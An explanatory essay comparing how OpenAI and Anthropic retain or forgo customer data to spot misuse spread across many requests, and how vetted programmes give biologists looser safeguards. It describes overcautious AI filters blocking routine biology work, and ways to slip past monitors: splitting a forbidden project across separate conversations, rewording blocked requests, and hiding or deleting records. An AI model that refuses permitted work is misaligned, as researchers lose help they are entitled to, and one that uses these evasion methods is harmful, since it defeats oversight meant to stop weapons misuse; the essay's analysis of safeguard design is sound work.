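Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, a provider promises not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals, banks and drug companies want such agreements because they send models confidential records. But an attacker who needs help for weeks or months may reveal the project only across many requests, and a provider that has deleted the earlier ones cannot compare them with later ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that checking one exchange at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models, but at first they disagreed about who should hold the records.

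### An essay in five requests

Suppose the tutoring app from the earlier example lets the model help with essays but not write whole ones, and a check blocks any request for more than half an essay. On Monday, a student asks for a sample introduction to an essay on the causes of the First World War. Over the next three days, the student asks for sample paragraphs on alliances, the arms race and the assassination in Sarajevo. On Friday, the student asks for a sample conclusion. Each request is for about a fifth of an essay, so all five pass and the student ends up with a whole essay.

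The check would probably have caught this in a single conversation, because an app normally sends the earlier messages with each new one. The student started a new conversation every day, and the check had no way to connect them. A system that kept all five requests could assess them together. It would also flag a diligent student who read five samples and then wrote an original essay, so keeping the text would not eliminate false positives.

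Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example from cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

### What a provider could see under ZDR

Before August 2026, OpenAI screened zero data retention (ZDR) traffic as it passed through. If the monitor flagged an exchange, OpenAI could withhold the answer or act against the account, but it kept no outputs for a person to review afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that these checks evaluate each interaction individually.

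A provider can keep the results of its checks without keeping the text it checked. Anthropic does this for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), storing the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. OpenAI normally keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Under ZDR it excludes the customer's content from them, so the logs could apparently still include classifier results.

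Stored results are enough to catch someone the classifiers block 40 times in an afternoon. They don't help with the essay, because a record of five passes looks the same whoever sent the requests. A provider that keeps only results also can't search old traffic the way Anthropic searched its contractors' chats.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default on its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires every prompt and output from these models to be retained for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Customers could keep ZDR for older models, but had to turn on retention in at least part of their account to use the new ones.

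Automated systems examine the stored text first. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the commentary *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

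Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion, and a jailbreaking method that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. The jailbreaking method is a fairly weak reason to store text, since a provider that keeps classifier results could notice hundreds of blocked attempts anyway. Projects that never trigger a block are a much better reason to store it.

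In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. A company has little to gain from exaggerating such risks, so the prediction is reasonable evidence that Anthropic believed retention was essential, though not that Anthropic was right.

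As predicted, many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, did not run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the private questions.

Thirty days is also short for biology, since it would cover only about half of a project as long as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. But at the trial participants' average rate, a 30-day record would still hold roughly 450 prompts. That should be plenty for software looking for a persistent pattern, though a slower attacker would leave fewer.

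### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It agreed with Anthropic about the problem, writing that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that people may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

OpenAI objected to making customers hand over their data. It argued that many organisations hold health data, financial records or proprietary research, and that letting a provider keep this material would conflict with their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. For example, a drug company might have signed a contract with a hospital that forbids it from leaving patients' records with anyone else. Better security at the AI provider would not release the company from that contract.

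Stored data can also become evidence in a lawsuit. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it did not keep their data.

OpenAI began rolling out the system in phases on 22 September. The consultancy Convective describes the steps in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, based on OpenAI's guide for developers:

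1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy.
4. If automated review finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert.

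If the customer also manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the records. OpenAI's software still has to read the text to find a pattern, so the promise applies to OpenAI's staff, not its software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point about both OpenAI and Anthropic and adds that, as of late August, neither had published an independent audit of its design.

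The first step could matter a great deal for biology. In the essay example, every request looks acceptable, so a classifier that refers only suspicious exchanges would refer none of them, and the system would have to rely on sampling. If it samples one exchange in ten, it has about an 8% chance of storing at least two of the five requests, the minimum needed to connect anything, and a one in 100,000 chance of storing all five.

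A long project is much easier to catch, because the same one-in-ten sampling rate would keep about 45 of the 450 prompts that a trial participant might send in 30 days. OpenAI could also refer everything its topical classifier recognises as biology. That would store nearly all the relevant exchanges, but the customer would hold far more data. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and Convective's account of the guide gives neither the real rate nor the threshold for a referral.

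OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its current data rules refer customers to an appendix of that paper. A paper can explain how the encryption works, but customers and outsiders also need a way to confirm that the running system matches the explanation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something.

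### Anthropic moves the records to its customers

According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports the day after OpenAI's preview that Anthropic would also let customers hold the data. He said the company had been working on the plan with more than 100 customers, so the plan was probably not just a response to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

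Anthropic announced the plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. As described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the plan still requires records to be kept long enough to compare them across time and accounts, but lets customers keep them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

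Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as Anthropic backing away from its policy after enterprises pushed back. Anthropic backed away only partly, since it still requires 30 days' retention by default, and customers must be eligible for another arrangement to avoid leaving data with Anthropic. By early December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed the new safeguards as one of three such arrangements for the API.

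In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with full ZDR, mostly for internal business applications. The restriction is sensible because a company knows its employees much better than the developer of a public app knows its users. For these customers, Anthropic gave up the retention it had called essential in August. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the real-time classifiers still apply and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

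OpenAI's current rules let it withdraw ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models and customers, after notifying the customers in writing. Under one alternative, Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on infrastructure it manages, and its staff do not read the content unless the law requires them to. Under another, Safety Retention, staff may read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI uses Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

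| Arrangement | Location of the text | What the provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, for referred or sampled exchanges | Category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | No text, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged exchanges | Flagged text |
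| Anthropic: standard 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged text, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

Large customers welcomed the change at Anthropic. Scott DePasquale, president of a group of bank security chiefs, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that eight of the group's members helped to define who would hold the data and the keys and when a person could look. Wells Fargo said its logs would stay in an environment it managed, under its own keys. OpenAI's early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next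 Web. These reactions are good evidence that businesses can accept the designs, but very little evidence about whether the designs catch anyone, since a bank has no particular way of knowing that.

### Contesting a mistaken flag

Under Anthropic's standard rule, a reviewer can open a flagged exchange and see that it concerns a vaccine. The customer may never have to do anything, but an outsider will have read its confidential research.

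When an alert arrives under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has to decide whether to act, but nobody there can read the customer's questions unless the customer agrees. OpenAI would need to read them to tell whether a high-severity biological alert came from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker.

The customer can investigate in its own systems and share relevant material with OpenAI to appeal or to explain legitimate work. So a drug company may have to choose between losing access and disclosing part of an unpublished project, which it signed up for ZDR to avoid. It may also have to act quickly, because the stored records expire after 30 days. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

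Anthropic's newer system lets the customer make the first decision. This could work very well at a drug company, whose biosafety officer can look up whether the flagged scientist is on an approved project. An outside reviewer could spend hours on the scientist's text and still be unsure. The system would work badly at the tutoring company, which probably employs no biologist.

### What an uncooperative customer could hide

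A lone novice is unlikely to get a ZDR agreement, since both companies approve customers individually. Misuse is more likely to come from an employee, a thief with a stolen API key, or an end user of the customer's product. In each case, an honest customer has good reason to help and can find the person more easily than the provider can. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

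Detection is difficult when the customer is itself trying to get around the safeguards, or would rather not know whether its users are. If the provider keeps the text of requests, such a customer cannot remove it, but can still obscure who made each request by leaving out safety identifiers.

A customer that holds the text could delete records, block access to them or share only the parts that look innocent. OpenAI should be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, and could reasonably treat missing records as grounds for suspension. But it would not learn what the record contained, and an honest company that had misconfigured its storage would look much the same. OpenAI would still have its real-time checks, which run before the customer can interfere. It would mainly lose the ability to connect one exchange with another, and any proof of what happened.

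OpenAI could then impose Safety Retention. Under its own rules, it must notify the customer first, so a dishonest customer would know to stop, and the new records would cover only activity after the notice. That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop the activity, but it is a poor result if the police need evidence.

A more basic problem with Anthropic's newer design is that the flags go to the customer, so a company misusing Claude would be warned that its misuse had been detected. Anthropic does not say in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a flag about biological weapons, or whether it would find out. Its enforcement systems presumably still cover such accounts, as they do under the temporary ZDR arrangement, but the company has told customers that their own staff "take it from there".

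### How to find out which approach detects more

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate. Alert counts would not be a substitute, because the companies have different customers and a system can produce more alerts by raising more false alarms.

A fair test would plant the same projects in both systems. Testers with approved accounts could spread each project over several weeks and many conversations, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology that both companies had agreed to treat as forbidden. The test should include projects in which no single request triggers a classifier, since these are the reason to look across requests. It should also include working virologists with long, repetitive and legitimate projects. It should measure the share of planted projects each system found, how many answers the testers had received before each project was found, and how many virologists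 each system flagged.

Anthropic could answer part of the question without a new test, because it has stored traffic from its strongest models since June. It could report how many confirmed cases of misuse in that traffic its real-time classifiers missed and it found only by comparing requests. If there were almost none, the argument for retaining anyone's data would be much weaker. If there were many, Anthropic could rerun those cases using only the exchanges that a system like OpenAI's would have referred or sampled, and count how many it still found.

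That comparison would measure detection by software. To measure the value of letting people read flagged text, the companies would need to give one group of reviewers the text and another group only its category and severity, then compare how many attackers each group stopped and how many biologists it wrongly cut off. Where customers do the reviewing, the test would also need to include customers that respond slowly or not at all.

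## Access for biologists whose legitimate work is blocked

Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it targets, so they may need the same practical help that AI companies try to keep from someone making a weapon. Anthropic gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a very accurate classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same text.

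In June 2025, OpenAI said that its models would by default give the public only high-level answers in fields such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering. A biologist can be denied a detailed answer because of this policy or because a monitor wrongly flags the question. OpenAI tuned its monitors to miss few harmful requests, at the risk of more false alarms. Vetting biologists makes sense if the policy is the obstacle, but reducing false alarms requires more accurate monitors.

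### How much routine biology the safeguards stop

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, published in 2026 by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that operates it as an agent. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

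That comparison is less damning than it looks, because the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to resemble ordinary research and because LatchBio's customers would benefit from looser safeguards. But the combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the stricter systems mostly refused more work of both kinds, and were not much better at telling dangerous work from safe work.

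API filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused 4%. The filters therefore caused about ten in every eleven refusals. OpenAI's scores for unnecessary refusals leave out the monitors, so they may miss most of the refusals a biologist encounters.

LatchBio thinks that letting a model reason about whether to accept a task could help. When it asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, compared with 4% when asked to do them, so some of the gain may come from rejecting more tasks of every kind. LatchBio calls these results preliminary because the API filters left few decisions to the models.

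Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests can disrupt long tasks. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, the safeguarded system allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. An agent that made 20 such requests overnight would have about a 38% chance of finishing without a block, assuming blocks are independent.

### What researchers report

In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher describes relying on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work overnight before a deadline in August 2026, but it stopped with a biology warning. The researcher had reported essentially the same problem a year earlier. A self-described virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer on whether the acidity inside cells changes while a virus replicates. Someone studying diabetes wrote that Astra ran an extra check on every turn of the conversation, and another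 user could not get a finished manuscript proofread.

Another forum user, csernab, complained in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* of being blocked when debugging code and searching for papers, especially since GPT-5.6. The monitors are a more likely cause than GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which rarely refused harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests.

These posts cannot show how common the problem is. People whose requests go through rarely write about it, and nobody appears to have checked who the posters were.

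Most of the work in these complaints seems far removed from weapons, and vetting is a poor way to unblock it. Anthropic's retraining of Fable's classifier in August 2026 probably helped these users more, because they did not have to prove who they were. The harder cases are more like the one in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a first-person account of safeguards that restricted questions about vaccine design. Its author asks whether a model could deduce a good intention. It mostly can't, because an attacker can also claim to be designing a vaccine, so the provider needs some evidence about the person from outside the conversation.

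### OpenAI's programmes for vetted organisations

In June 2025, OpenAI promised to give vetted institutions fuller access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the resulting arrangement for selected institutions with existing service agreements. Institutions requested an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considered their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use biology, but OpenAI still blocked help with weapons and other acute risks and continued to monitor for abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers.

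In 2026, OpenAI opened a broader route, described in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An organisation can apply through a web form without an existing OpenAI account. OpenAI requires proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation, as well as a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee use of the programme.

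OpenAI considered biosafety controls under the earlier programme, but the published requirements do not mention them, though OpenAI can request more documents at any time. Much of the rest relies on the applicant's word, since the organisation confirms its controls by ticking boxes. False information is a breach of contract, but that will worry a university much more than somebody who has set up a front company, so stopping a dishonest applicant depends mainly on the identity and affiliation checks.

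Approval covers only the uses described in the application, which can include vaccine development, genomics, laboratory support and supervised teaching. OpenAI does not list the blocks it lifts, but they include some on laboratory troubleshooting. It can suspend access without a refund or add conditions whenever it considers this necessary.

GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for life sciences research, has its own application process. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. Participating organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. Under its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI extends trusted access to government scientists, national laboratories and nonprofit biosecurity groups, among others. The approved uses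 exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible.

OpenAI's application page for Trusted Access gives no figures for applications or approvals and no deadline for a decision. In *Request access*, the form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, OpenAI warned that the release was limited and that organisations it could not admit might be eligible later. A laboratory cannot plan a project around such uncertain access. OpenAI could publish the median wait and the share of applicants it approves, broken down by country and type of organisation, without giving attackers useful information.

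### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic offers classifier exemptions to vetted organisations, but not to every scientist it supports. According to Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, funded projects that might trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Researchers who receive free API credits through the AI for Science programme get no exemption from the usage policy and are subject to Anthropic's standard enforcement.

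In late August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to the Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme that would let life sciences professionals use its stronger Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program appears to have grown out of this work. Anthropic describes it as access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

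| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed dual-use answers |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Mainline models for approved biology research |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations | A specialised life sciences model |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals; vetted organisations for Mythos 5.2 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |

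Including Opus and Sonnet is a good idea because a virologist who needs help with a failed experiment may not need Anthropic's most capable model. A weaker model with looser safeguards could help with less risk.

### Scientists without an institution to vouch for them

The virologist in Taiwan was using a personal account because the university had no institutional account and no budget for one. OpenAI's newer application process removes part of this obstacle, since an organisation no longer needs an existing agreement. But somebody with authority to bind the university still has to apply, and an independent scientist has no organisation to ask. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if anyone uses the access in violation of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. A large drug company has lawyers to assess that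 risk, but a small university may decide that one virologist's research is not worth it.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for vetting organisations. A university can supervise its scientists, investigate a complaint and stop an experiment, none of which an AI company can do from a conversation. A doctorate shows that a person has the skills to do the work safely, but it is weak evidence of good intentions, and those skills would make a malicious person more dangerous.

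A doctoral student in immunology on the same forum thread proposed yearly checks of individuals' backgrounds, published papers and proof that they work in biology. The student conceded that background checks would be easier for US citizens. The proposal would help scientists with a public record, but it would still favour established researchers over new ones and would not provide anyone to supervise researchers after the checks.

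A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, might be able to vouch for its members. Anthropic already verifies principal investigators for one of its plans for academic and nonprofit scientists, and lets them add researchers from their laboratories. That plan does not unlock restricted biology, but the same arrangement could support a modest exemption. A laboratory would not have to wait for its whole university to join, and someone would still be responsible for how its members use the model.

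Wealth and nationality also affect who gets access. OpenAI initially offered GPT-Rosalind only to US enterprise customers, and eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait nearly five months, until 11 September 2026. When export controls on Claude Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for some US organisations. The researcher whose Codex task stopped overnight argued that such restrictions further disadvantage scientists in Brazil and elsewhere who already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies.

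A company may find it harder to verify a laboratory abroad or learn whom it works with. That justifies asking for more evidence, but it is a weak reason to exclude a whole country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends basing access rules on the risk of the tool and the kind of access a user receives, and balancing security against fair access. It also argues that supervised access through an API can make such tools available to more people. Under that approach, a small laboratory could get help with low-risk organisms after a simple check, and a company would reserve its most demanding checks for work on dangerous pathogens.

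### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting an organisation does not guarantee that every request from its account is legitimate. A dishonest employee or someone who steals an API key could do more harm with a vetted account than with an ordinary one, because the provider has removed some of the safeguards.

OpenAI requires trusted customers to report suspected or actual misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. This requirement helps only if the customer notices the problem, and Anthropic discovered its contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview only through an outside tip. Continued monitoring is therefore at least as important as the initial checks.

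Monitoring a trusted account is difficult because its scientists ask dual-use questions as part of their approved work, so a malicious insider's questions may look much like a colleague's. But a provider that has approved a specific project can compare later requests with it. If a laboratory approved for influenza vaccines starts asking about an unrelated toxin, a reviewer has a good reason to call the named contact. With an anonymous virologist, the provider would have less information to judge requests by. The comparison would not, however, expose an insider whose misuse stays within the approved subject.

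Checking credentials is a particularly weak defence against malicious experts. All five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Whatever their intentions, some of them would presumably have passed a credential check, so a provider also has to assess the proposed research.

### When rewording looks like circumvention

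A scientist who cannot get trusted access may try again. On the forum, the user with the unread manuscript asked whether there was any way to bypass the warnings. The user wanted a spelling check, but the question, taken alone, sounds like an attempt to defeat a safeguard.

OpenAI advises users to retry a blocked request in a narrower form, but it also treats repeated attempts to get forbidden help as a warning sign. Suppose a virologist's question is wrongly flagged, and the virologist rewords it twice in new conversations and is wrongly flagged both times. Under the three-flag rule in the earlier example, those three flags, all from one question, would be enough to prompt action against the account.

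An invitation to apply for trusted access would solve this for someone at an eligible organisation. For everyone else, OpenAI could count reworded versions of the same question as one event when deciding whether to investigate. This would help distinguish someone who asks the same harmless question three times from someone who seeks forbidden help with three successive stages of a project. It would help less with a virologist whose project raises a new dual-use question every day. A person would still need to review that virologist's work.
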